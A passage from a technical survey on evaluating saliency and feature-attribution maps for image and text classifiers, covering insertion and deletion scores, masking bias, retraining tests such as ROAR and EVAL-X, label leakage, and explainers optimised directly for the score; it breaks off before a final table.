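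Another useful check is to run the same search for a class that the classifier did not predict. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* uses the term "soundness" for the requirement that a method should not be able to produce masked images that make the network give a different label. If a search can find pixels in a photograph of a cat that make the network almost certain of "dog", finding pixels that make it certain of "cat" proves very little. Carter and colleagues searched only for the predicted class.

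### Evidence that the test images are unfamiliar

Gomez and colleagues recorded how a ResNet50 trained to recognise bird species internally represented 100 pictures as the deletion test masked them or the insertion test unblurred them. They then used UMAP, which places similar representations close together on a flat map, to compare these with the representations of 500 unaltered photographs. With 40% of a picture masked, its representation was already far from those of the unaltered photographs. Blurring also moved the representations away, but less far.

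The flat map distorts distances, and an unusual representation does not always lead to a wrong prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the test images are unfamiliar to the network, but it does not measure how much this changes the scores. Gomez and colleagues add that most classifiers are built on the assumption that the picture contains an object, which these tests remove by design.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and made it harder for the model to use the remaining pixels. LIME explanations, which depend on masked images, became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

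*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines the same problem in text classifiers, where the features are words. Hase and colleagues concede that when one trained model's output changes, replacing the features is certainly what changed it. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from data. A model has no data from which to learn about inputs unlike those it was trained on, so its response to them depends partly on its random starting weights and its designers' settings. The failure of one ResNet18 to recognise another ResNet18's pixel subsets fits this argument well.

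Hase and colleagues also showed that explanations can look better when the inputs are unfamiliar. They searched for small sets of words that would preserve a model's confidence. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the best of the random sets they tried gave ordinary models 1.5 percentage points more confidence than the full text did. For models also trained on text with most of the words removed, the best sets gave 15.4 points less. This measure changed little on the other datasets. But on every dataset, removing the words picked by a random search reduced confidence less in the retrained models than in the ordinary ones, with a difference of up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that a search can more easily find sets that drive confidence to 0 or 1 when the inputs are out-of-distribution.

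This objection applies to exact Shapley values as well as to the test, because any erratic response to masking is already part of those values. A comparison of two estimators is still fair if both use the same masking rule, but the values themselves are less useful, because they may be a poor guide to how the classifier handles a complete photograph.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

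Masking affects some classifiers more than others. A convolutional network applies small filters across the whole picture, so its calculations include whatever fills the hidden regions. With a vision transformer, an evaluator can drop the hidden patches from the input. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this greatly reduced the bias caused by masking. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked images that ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong classes, while transformers that dropped the hidden patches classified them correctly.

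Transformers can also overinterpret images. When Carter and colleagues masked single pixels instead of dropping patches, they found a meaningless subset of pixels that was sufficient for a vision transformer to classify the image, although they show only one example.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, measured how insertion scores vary with the classifier's architecture. They trained four networks to recognise patterns of defects on silicon wafers and explained each with a method suited to its design. ViT-Tiny, an ordinary vision transformer, got Attention Rollout, which traces the network's attention weights from layer to layer. The other three got Grad-CAM. Two of these were convolutional networks, and the third, Swin-Tiny, is a transformer that keeps its features on a grid as convolutional networks do. Jia and colleagues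 then explained all four with RISE, which needs no access to a network's internals. They repeated the comparison on photographs of manufactured products, which the networks had to classify as good or defective. The insertion scores were:

| Classifier | Wafers, own method | Wafers, RISE | Products, own method | Products, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.531 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
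| DenseNet121 | 0.501 | 0.823 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.480 | 0.823 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.689 | 0.818 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

On the wafer images, ViT-Tiny scored far higher than the other three networks when each was explained with its own method. With RISE, it came last and all four scores were within 0.04 of each other, so most of its lead came from Attention Rollout rather than the network. On the product photographs, however, the scores were further apart with RISE than with the networks' own methods.

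The product photographs also show that a high score can come from the classifier alone. With RISE, DenseNet121 had an insertion score of 0.937 and a deletion score of 0.938. A random ranking would have equal scores on average, so the map seems to have identified very little, yet its insertion score was higher than any on the wafers. One likely reason is that there were only two classes and the test used only defective products. A network that labels almost any masked picture "defective" will score well whichever pixels are restored first.

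Jia and colleagues tested how the choice of replacement pixels affects the score for deletion only. On the wafers, ViT-Tiny had the best deletion score when zeros replaced the deleted pixels (0.221), but ranked third of four when a blur replaced them (0.693). On the product photographs, its maps were the most plausible, overlapping more with the true defects than those from the other networks' own methods, but the least faithful as measured by deletion score.

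Rankings of explanation methods may not carry over between architectures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight classifiers and found an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings. Grad-CAM placed its highest value inside a box around the object for 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on one of the transformers, where a random point would have landed inside the box for 61%. This test measures plausibility, so it does not prove that rankings by inclusion score vary as much. The results are still a good reason to repeat a comparison on the network that people will use.

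### Scores from different classifiers

Two classifiers that make identical predictions can have different insertion scores because one is more confident. Suppose a picture has three regions, and the probability of the correct class rises from 0.1 to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99 as the regions are added back. The area under this curve is 0.81. Suppose a second classifier's log-odds are always half as large. With two classes, it makes the same predictions, but its probabilities are 0.25, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.91, and the area is 0.75.

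Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, argue that insertion curves from differently calibrated models cannot be compared directly. They propose rescaling the average curve so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. In the example, the areas become 0.80 and 0.75. Much of the difference remains because rescaling corrects the curve's height but not its shape. Top-1 agreement would remove the difference here, because the two classifiers always predict the same class, but it would not correct for differences in how robust networks are to masking.

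Rescaling each image separately creates another problem when the full picture and the starting image have nearly the same score, because dividing by a gap close to zero gives a meaningless result. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a comparison of six models that detect whether a driver's eyes are open, required a minimum gap for this reason. All six models met the requirement on only 49 of 500 images.

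Different corrections can also lead to opposite conclusions about which networks have better explanations. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared versions of one vision transformer with many of their weights removed. In versions retrained to copy another network's outputs, the explanation's lead over a random map grew by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed, but the insertion area divided by the network's confidence in the full picture fell in both cases.

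An evaluator needs none of these corrections when comparing two maps of the same picture for one classifier, with the same starting image and the same regions. Both curves then have the same end points and reflect the same classifier's confidence and quirks under masking, so any difference in area is due to the order of the regions.

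## Scoring with a model trained on masked images

Even when two maps are compared fairly, an ordinary classifier's output may depend on how unusual a partly hidden image looks rather than on the evidence still visible. The main remedy is to compute the score with a network trained on images with missing parts.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method being tested. It replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

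They first tried ranking pixels at random on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the complete photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of photographs with 90% of their pixels removed. A network retrained on such photographs classified 63.53% of them correctly. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network rather than from lost information, which agrees with what Carter and colleagues later found with random pixels.

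An artificial dataset shows how this can mislead an evaluator. Only four of its 16 features carried information, and Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative ones first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon dropped, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not change until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

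They also tested the reverse procedure, Keep And Retrain, which keeps the top pixels and replaces the rest. It is the closest relative of Inclusion AUC among the retraining tests. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on ImageNet in per cent, and both columns leave 10% of the pixels visible:

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
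| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared each combine the gradient maps of 15 noisy copies of the picture. The edge filter does not use the network. In the removal test, three popular gradient methods did worse than a random ranking, and ROAR became known for this result.

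The second column puts the seven rankings in exactly the opposite order. Hooker and colleagues describe keeping pixels as an easier task that separates methods poorly, and the differences do shrink when more pixels are kept (at 30%, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are ahead of random again). But this doesn't explain the reversal at 10%. They noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Scattered pixels preserve a rough copy of the scene, while a clump shows only part of an object. Scores on both tests probably depend on the arrangement of the pixels as well as their importance.

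### The retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they score is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That seems right, but unchanged accuracy is much weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative to the original network. For the skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, a faithful map ranks the ruler first, so ROAR erases the rulers from every training picture. The new network then learns to use the mole, accuracy hardly changes, and the faithful map gets a bad score.

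*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that retrained models reveal more about which features matter in the dataset than about the particular model. This is a serious problem for Shapley values. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that when DeepSHAP, a Shapley estimator, chose which pixels to remove, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels were gone. ROAR can't show whether DeepSHAP's values were poor or the retrained networks found other evidence that the original network did not use.

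It also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which takes 120 networks. It reported the test only for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much training.

### When the mask spells out the answer

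A less obvious flaw of retraining is that the network can learn the class from the position of the revealed pixels. Suppose an explanation method reveals only the top left corner of each cat picture and only the bottom right corner of each dog picture, and both corners show plain wall. A network trained on these masked pictures soon learns that a visible top left corner means "cat", and it classifies every test picture correctly without any evidence from the animal.

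Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that L2X can encode the class in its choice of features. L2X trains two networks together, one that selects features and one that predicts the class from the selection. When it could select only one pixel per MNIST digit, it still reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's value doesn't identify a digit, but its position can, because there are 784 positions and only ten digits to encode. Jethani and colleagues also prove that one selected feature is always enough to encode the class when the features determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

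ROAR trains its networks on the selected pixels in the same way, so they can learn the same code. This keeps accuracy high, which makes the explanation method look worse in the removal test but better in Keep And Retrain and in any inclusion curve built by retraining.

### One evaluation model for all masks

Their solution, EVAL-X, trains a single network on masks that have nothing to do with the picture. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, it keeps every feature with probability one half, independently of the others, and the network $q$ learns to predict the label from the visible set $S$:

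$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[\log q(y\mid x_S)\bigr].$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimal model gives the true probability of each class given the visible features, for every possible set of visible features. Since the training masks are random, the positions of the hidden pixels carry no information about the class, so the network cannot learn to predict the class from the mask. EVAL-X classified 11.4% of the digits correctly from the single pixels L2X selected, which is close to guessing. REAL-X, a selection method that Jethani and colleagues designed with the same random masks, had an accuracy of 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

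EVAL-X uses one network in place of a separate network for every subset of features. The EVAL-X paper tested this substitution on three artificial datasets with 11 features, training all 2,048 separate networks for comparison. It scored four selection methods both ways by the area under the ROC curve. EVAL-X gave a lower score each time, by 0.001 to 0.027, and changed the order only once, between two methods that were nearly tied. This is reassuring for 11 features, where training can cover every subset many times.

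The FastSHAP experiment used the same idea with one change. Its evaluation model learns to reproduce the original classifier's output $f(x)$ instead of the true label, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\sum_y f_y(x)\,\ln\frac{f_y(x)}{q(y\mid x_S)}\Bigr].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of class probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The best possible $q$ gives the average of the classifier's output over all images that match the visible part. The evaluation model therefore also learns the classifier's mistakes, whereas EVAL-X would not.

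This answers much of the objection to ROAR, but not all. The evaluation model still measures how well the visible part predicts the classifier's output, whether or not the classifier uses that part. In the skin cancer example, a worrying mole predicts a ruler and therefore the classifier's output, so a map that ranks the mole first will get some credit.

Jethani and colleagues trained a surrogate of this kind on Imagenette in 73 minutes. An evaluation model of the same design should take about as long to train, and that one model can score every method at every step of the curve. By comparison, ROAR with eight methods, five levels and five runs would require training 200 networks, which would take about ten days at that speed.

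The documentation that Jethani and colleagues released with their PyTorch code mentions the option of training one model that accepts missing features from the start. If that model is also the classifier in use, the objection no longer applies, because the same network is both explained and used for scoring. This option helps only people who are free to choose their classifier.

### Nearly all training masks show about half the picture

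The published recipe for the FastSHAP evaluation model draws masks uniformly from all subsets of the superpixels, which favors masks that show about half the picture. This is the same as tossing a fair coin for each of the 196 superpixels, so the number left visible has a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{196}/2 = 7$. About 99.8% of the masks show between 77 and 119 superpixels, or 39 to 61% of the picture.

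An inclusion curve runs from 0 to 100% of the picture, and nearly four fifths of that range consists of sizes that practically never occurred in the evaluation model's training. This includes the early part of the curve, where a good map should begin to outperform weaker ones. A training mask has about a one in $10^{33}$ chance of showing less than 10% of the picture, and only one or two masks in a million are expected to show a third or less.

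The proof that the best $q$ is right for every subset still holds, because every subset has some chance of being drawn. But that chance is about $10^{-59}$ for each subset, and the proof assumes unlimited data, which no training run comes close to having. In practice, the network must extrapolate from half-visible images to nearly empty ones. The test with 11 features does not check this extrapolation, because with so few features the coin tosses regularly produce small subsets.

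Other ways of drawing masks are easy to compare, because only the probability of each size changes:

| How training draws the mask | Less than 10% visible | 39 to 61% visible |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin for each superpixel | about $10^{-33}$ | 99.8% |
| Number of visible superpixels drawn uniformly from 0 to 196 | 10% | 22% |
| KernelSHAP's weights | 31% | 8% |

FastSHAP trained its surrogate model with KernelSHAP's weights, which produce many nearly empty and nearly complete pictures. The evaluation model was trained on few such pictures, although it has to score them. Choosing the number of kept superpixels uniformly seems natural for an inclusion curve, because every step then gets the same amount of training. This would only require drawing a probability uniformly between 0 and 1 for each picture and keeping each superpixel with that probability instead of one half.

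All of this applies to the procedure described in the paper. The released code may well use a better method to draw the masks for the evaluation model, but its documentation does not specify how it draws them.

The shape of the hidden area matters as well as its size. Coin tosses produce speckled masks, and a given block of 5 by 5 superpixels is completely hidden in only one mask in $2^{25}$. Even with 100 possible positions for such a block, fewer than one mask in 300,000 contains one. A smooth map that reveals an object first leaves large blocks of background hidden for much of the curve. But a noisy map reveals scattered superpixels, so its pictures are much more like the training masks.

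This could have contributed to the odd result of 2021. If the evaluation model handles scattered masks better, it will agree with the classifier more often whether a noisy map is used to add regions or to remove them. KernelSHAP-S had higher Inclusion and Exclusion AUCs than FastSHAP on both datasets. Noise also affects the two scores in other ways, so this is only a guess, but repeating the experiment with a better mask distribution would test it. Random masks made of larger blobs would help with shape, but the masks must not follow the explanations, since that would bring the codes back.

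There is some evidence of how badly the network extrapolates at the complete-image end of the curve. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues compared networks trained on random masks with the original classifiers on complete inputs. The areas under the ROC curve were practically the same (0.951 against 0.947 on retinal photographs, for example). Nobody seems to have made the equivalent check at the nearly empty end, which would require a separate network trained only on, say, 5% masks.

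### Choosing the evidence to suit the label

A perfect evaluation model would prevent codes from being hidden in an explanation's mask but would not prevent label leakage, in which the explanation contains real evidence selected to suit a chosen class.

Suppose a blurry picture has two informative regions, A and B. A looks like a cat's ear, and 80% of pictures with such an ear show cats. B looks like a dog's tail, and 80% of pictures with such a tail show dogs. Half of the pictures with both show cats. The probability of a cat is also one half when nothing is visible.

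If the picture's true label is "cat" and the method explains that label, the map ranks A first. With only A visible, a perfect evaluation model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.8. If the true label is "dog", the map ranks B first, and with only B visible the model assigns "dog" 0.8. Either way, half of the picture seems to predict the label better than the whole picture, for which the model assigns the label only 0.5. The extra accuracy comes from the label itself, because the method used it to decide what to show.

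No method that uses only the picture can do this on average. If such a method always shows A first, the model gives the true label a probability of 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The average log-likelihood of the true label is then −0.92, compared with −0.69 for the complete picture and −0.22 for the method that used the label. Jethani and colleagues prove the general result with the data processing inequality, by which processing an input cannot add information about the label.

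A method is class-dependent if it gives a different map for each class, as SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and FastSHAP do. An explanation can mislead by leaving out a word. For example, a hospital note might indicate that a patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but an explanation that omits "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80% to a reader.

Exact Shapley values also depend on the class. In the cat and dog picture, they are 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B when the class is "cat", and the reverse for "dog". A perfectly accurate estimator would therefore leak just as much as an approximate one.

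### SHAP-KL

Jethani and colleagues avoid choosing a class with SHAP-KL, whose value function compares the probabilities of all classes at once:

$$v(S)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_S)\bigr).$$

SHAP-KL estimates the Shapley values of this function with KernelSHAP's regression, and FastSHAP-KL trains an explainer to output them. Each picture gets one map instead of one per class. In the cat and dog picture, the empty set and the full set both have the value 0, because the model gives even odds for both, while A alone and B alone each have the value −0.22. The Shapley values of A and B are therefore both 0. These values are sensible as a description of the picture's overall probabilities, but they don't show where the cat is.

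This value function closely matches the score in their paper, the area under the curve of the true label's average log-likelihood. They prove that, among methods that do not see the label, the ranking with the largest area is the one whose predictions from the visible parts have the smallest KL divergence from the full prediction, averaged over the curve. SHAP-KL does not find that ranking, because it averages over all subsets, while the curve adds parts in one order.

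### The clinical experiments

The test used three kinds of medical data. The classifiers checked heart recordings for a conduction fault, graded diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and predicted from discharge notes whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

First, Jethani and colleagues gave the class-dependent methods the true labels. On all three datasets, the evaluation model did better with a subset of features selected by many of these methods than with all the features, as expected if the explanations leak the label. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly stayed below the level reached with all the features. They rose slightly above it in two cases, which in theory cannot happen with a perfect evaluation model, so the excess gives an idea of the model's error. The class-dependent methods exceeded the level by more. On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP-S exceeded it but SHAP-KL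 did not.

Then they repeated the comparison with maps for the predicted class, as most people would use them. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| KernelSHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
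| KernelSHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |

The KL methods have an advantage, but not on every dataset. FastSHAP-KL does much better than FastSHAP on the retinal photographs, and SHAP-KL clearly does better than KernelSHAP-S on the heart recordings. On the notes, the class-dependent versions are slightly better, but the methods differ little. All eight that Jethani and colleagues tested there score between −0.635 and −0.614, while a constant guess scores −0.693 because half of the patients returned.

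The retinal test set is balanced, but in the full dataset 73.5% of the photographs were normal and only 2% had the most severe grade. An evaluation model that learned those frequencies would score about −2.49 on a fully hidden test image, compared with −1.61 for an even guess. Part of each score therefore reflects how quickly adding pixels in the map's order moves the model's prediction away from "normal". The guarantee against leakage also assumes that the test and training images have the same class proportions, so FastSHAP-KL's slight excess on this dataset need not come from estimation error.

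None of this ranks the methods by the accuracy of their Shapley values. SHAP-KL and KernelSHAP-S estimate Shapley values for two different functions, and the score uses a function very close to the one for SHAP-KL.

### Can agreement with the predicted label reveal leakage?

The 2021 FastSHAP experiment explained the classifier's predicted class and counted how often the evaluation model chose the same class. The predicted class depends only on the picture, so the maps cannot leak the true label on average. They can still make the predicted class look too likely. An example in the appendix of *Don't be fooled* provides a way to check whether the score would detect this.

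Pictures have two patches, each either on or off. The first is on in 80% of pictures and the second in 50%, independently. If the first is on and the second off, the picture certainly belongs to class 1. Otherwise class 1 has a probability of 0.5 and two other classes have 0.25 each. The classifier always predicts class 1. The explanation shows the first patch if it is on, and the second patch if the first is off:

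| First patch | Second patch | Share of pictures | Class 1, full picture | Patch shown | Class 1, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 40% | 0.5 | first | 0.75 |
| on | off | 40% | 1.0 | first | 0.75 |
| off | on | 10% | 0.5 | second | 0.5 |
| off | off | 10% | 0.5 | second | 0.9 |

The last row is the worst. The explanation hides the first patch exactly when it is off, so the evaluation model assumes that it is probably on and reports 0.9 where the truth is 0.5. Compare this with a plain explanation that always shows the first patch:

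| Score with one patch visible | Selective explanation | Always the first patch | Full picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the predicted class | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average probability of the predicted class | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average log-likelihood of the true label | −0.85 | −0.80 | −0.62 |

Agreement does not reflect the difference, because class 1 has the highest probability in every case. The average probability of the predicted class, used in the 2018 insertion test, is higher for the misleading explanation. Only the log-likelihood of the true label gives that explanation a worse score.

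With other numbers, agreement can even reward the selection. If the prediction for the cat and dog picture favours "cat" only very slightly, showing the ear first gives full agreement from then on, while showing the tail first gives a disagreement at the next step. The score does not show that the ear alone made a near tie look like a safe prediction. A log-likelihood curve can reveal this by rising above its end point. An agreement curve can barely rise above its end point, which is near 100% if the evaluation model imitates the classifier well.

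Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Someone who asks which regions support "cat" wants the ear ranked first, and Jethani and colleagues accept class-dependent maps for such uses, for instance to find the parts of a molecule that stop bacteria from growing. But the map can mislead a reader who takes its top regions as a fair summary of the picture. An evaluator can test for this with little extra computation by also scoring the map for the runner-up class, measuring agreement against that class. If the evaluation model predicts "dog" from the top regions of the "dog" map as readily as it predicts "cat" from those of the "cat" map, a high score for "cat" is weak evidence that the picture firmly supports "cat".

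## Explainers trained to maximise the score

Anyone who trusts Inclusion AUC could search directly for the ranking with the highest score instead of using the usual explanation methods. Li and colleagues did this for decision trees. Researchers have since done it for photographs, first by searching one image at a time and then by training networks to produce high-scoring maps for any image.

### Searching for a patch order

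Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, asked why researchers who judge maps by insertion and deletion don't also use those tests to make them. Their method, Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), ranks a vision transformer's input patches in two stages. It first takes a blurred picture and repeatedly restores the patch that gives the highest class probability, until the probability reaches 90% of its value for the full picture. On ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, this took about 48 of the 196 patches. MDA then ranks the remaining patches from the bottom up, starting from a black picture and repeatedly adding the patch that gives the lowest probability. To save time, it tries only 28 candidates per step, taken from an existing map, but one picture still takes about 13 seconds.

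A search that always adds the best next patch can miss the best order. Suppose a classifier gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.4 when only the saddle is visible and 0.2 for either wheel alone. The saddle with one wheel gives 0.5, the two wheels give 0.9, and the whole picture gives 1. The search adds the saddle first and gets an Inclusion AUC of 0.467. Adding the two wheels first gives 0.533, and this is also the Shapley order, because each wheel has a Shapley value of 0.37 and the saddle 0.27. In the earlier picture of a dog's face, body and lead, the same search finds the order that beats the exact Shapley ranking.

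Walker and colleagues tested MDA on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Its insertion score on ViT-B/16 was 0.856. The best of the seven other methods was Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), which runs the classifier on many subsets of patches, with 0.761. On deletion, MDA scored 0.232 and TIS 0.196, so MDA was worse there. A smaller test on 100 photographs shows how strongly the two goals conflict:

| Goal of the search | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
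|---|---|---|
| Insertion only | 0.888 | 0.501 |
| Deletion only | 0.710 | 0.151 |
| Both (MDA's usual setting) | 0.864 | 0.259 |

The order with the best insertion score has a deletion score of 0.501, about twice as bad as that of any ordinary method in the larger test. An evaluator who reported only insertion scores would rank this order first.

MDA also gives each patch an importance value based on the average of two changes in probability, one when the patch returns in the insertion test and one when it disappears in the deletion test. In the three-region picture, the changes for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.4 and 0 on insertion and 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on deletion, which average to the exact Shapley values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The averages match the Shapley values for any order if no more than two regions interact at once and both tests use the same replacement for hidden regions. However, MDA uses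 a blur for one test and black for the other, then adjusts the values to fall steadily along the ranking, so its maps may not be accurate Shapley estimates.

Walker and colleagues compared MDA with a sampling version of SHAP, but only on speed and on overlap with the object's outline. They describe SHAP as trying every order and keeping the one that scores best, whereas a Shapley value is an average over all orders.

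### What a less restricted search finds

MDA can only choose among whole patches. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, search over individual pixels instead. For each image, they optimise five nested masks, which show between 10% and 90% of the image, to raise the classifier's score for its original prediction.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, the resulting maps had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best ordinary method and 0.480 for RISE. The optimised maps also had the worst deletion score in the comparison, 0.207, and looked like scattered fragments. In a sample of 100 maps for another classifier, the largest connected piece contained an average of 2.4% of the top-ranked pixels.

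Zhang and McMillan then ran the optimiser on an all-black image, targeting each of 999 classes in turn. ResNet50 predicted the target class 97.1% of the time. The image contained no evidence for any class, but they replaced hidden pixels with the average colour instead of black, so the mask could draw a pattern in the two colours. Carter and colleagues had found meaningless pixels that were sufficient for a prediction, but those pixels came from a photograph of the class.

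Zhang and McMillan also switched off enough of the network's internal channels to halve the probability of the original prediction, starting with those that contributed most to it, and recomputed the insertion scores. RISE kept 38% of its score and the optimised maps kept 82%, so most of the optimised maps' score came from features that mattered little to the original prediction.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any adjustment that would push an internal activation further from its value on the full picture. With the strictest version, the black picture produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time, and the insertion score fell to 0.590. The lead over the best ordinary method shrank from 0.283 to 0.024. This suggests that most of the lead came from exploiting the test, although the restriction may also have blocked some legitimate improvements.

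### AHA and the differentiable sort

A search has to start again for every image. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) instead train one network per classifier. Their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), then produces a map in 16 milliseconds.

Training a network requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in the network's output affects the score. Sorting doesn't provide one. If region A has an importance of 0.7 and region B has 0.6, raising B to 0.65 leaves the score unchanged, but raising it past 0.7 swaps the two regions and makes the score jump.

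AHA replaces the sort with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Sinkhorn. It starts with a square table with a row for each region and a column for each place in the ranking. The places have target values evenly spaced from high to low, and an entry is larger when the region's importance $a_i$ is closer to the place's target. The method adds random noise to the entries, divides them by a temperature $\tau$, and takes exponentials. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. Each resulting entry is the share of that place assigned to that region.

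With only two regions and no noise, region 1's share of first place works out as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1-a_2)/(2\tau)}}.$$

Schinagl and colleagues use a temperature of 1. If the importances differ by 2, the picture after one insertion step shows region 1 at 73% strength and region 2 at 27%, with the starting image making up the rest. If they differ by 6, the strengths are 95% and 5%. A small change in importance now always changes the picture a little, so training can follow the gradient to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area.

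Schinagl and colleagues expected a network trained on single pixels to exploit fine patterns that the classifier happens to respond to. To prevent this, they trained the network to rank square regions instead, on a grid that varies at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 and shifts position each time. They also added a penalty that discourages isolated peaks in the map. The random grids gave a combined score (insertion minus deletion) of 0.715, against 0.671 to 0.710 for three fixed grids. This comparison can't show whether the measures worked, because exploiting such patterns would also raise the score, and none of the grids allowed control over single pixels.

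The main test covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred starting images. In an optional refinement, AHA adjusts its network to the picture at hand for three more training steps:

| Method | Insertion, ViT-B/16 | Deletion, ViT-B/16 | Insertion, ViT-B/32 | Deletion, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.565 | 0.147 |
| AHA, refined | 0.649 | 0.121 | 0.608 | 0.126 |
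| TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 0.609 | 0.170 |
| MDA | 0.611 | 0.156 | 0.594 | 0.197 |

Without refinement, AHA scores lower than TIS on insertion, although AHA was trained for this test and TIS was not. AHA does better on deletion. TIS also beats MDA in every column, whereas Walker and colleagues found that MDA beat TIS on insertion, using their own selection of photographs and a different blur.

Part of the optimised methods' advantage seems to depend on how the test fills hidden pixels. On Walker and colleagues' 5,000 photographs, the combined scores were 0.716 for AHA, 0.624 for MDA and 0.565 for TIS. With ROAD, which fills hidden pixels from their neighbours, the scores were 0.555 for AHA, 0.498 for MDA and 0.543 for TIS. The two scales may not be comparable, but AHA's lead over TIS almost disappeared and MDA scored below TIS.

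One experiment where the correct explanation was known supports AHA. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a ViT-B/16 with a white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. The retrained classifier correctly classified all the sunglasses pictures that contained the circle. An AHA explainer trained on the original classifier highlighted ordinary features of the class, but its map shifted towards the circle as they refined it on the retrained classifier. A map that stayed on the sunglasses would have been wrong. They show the shift only with example pictures.

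### Ra-NEM and the random number of pixels

Møller and colleagues found a simpler way to train Ra-NEM on the curve. The area is the average height of the curve over its steps, so the height at a randomly chosen step equals the area on average. In the three-region picture, the order A, B, C gives heights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The height at a randomly chosen step is therefore 0.767 on average, which is the area.

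For each training picture, Møller and colleagues draw six values of $k$, one from each sixth of the range. For each value, they keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and train the explainer to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full picture. They add random noise to the importance values so that lower-ranked pixels are occasionally selected. The mask is either on or off at each pixel, but the gradient comes from a smooth step centred on the cut-off, so pixels near the cut-off can move across it. The explainer takes the classifier's internal representations as input, not the picture itself, and the classifier doesn't change.

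They trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, which took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier, and tested it on 1,000 others. The score is insertion from a blur minus deletion to zeros:

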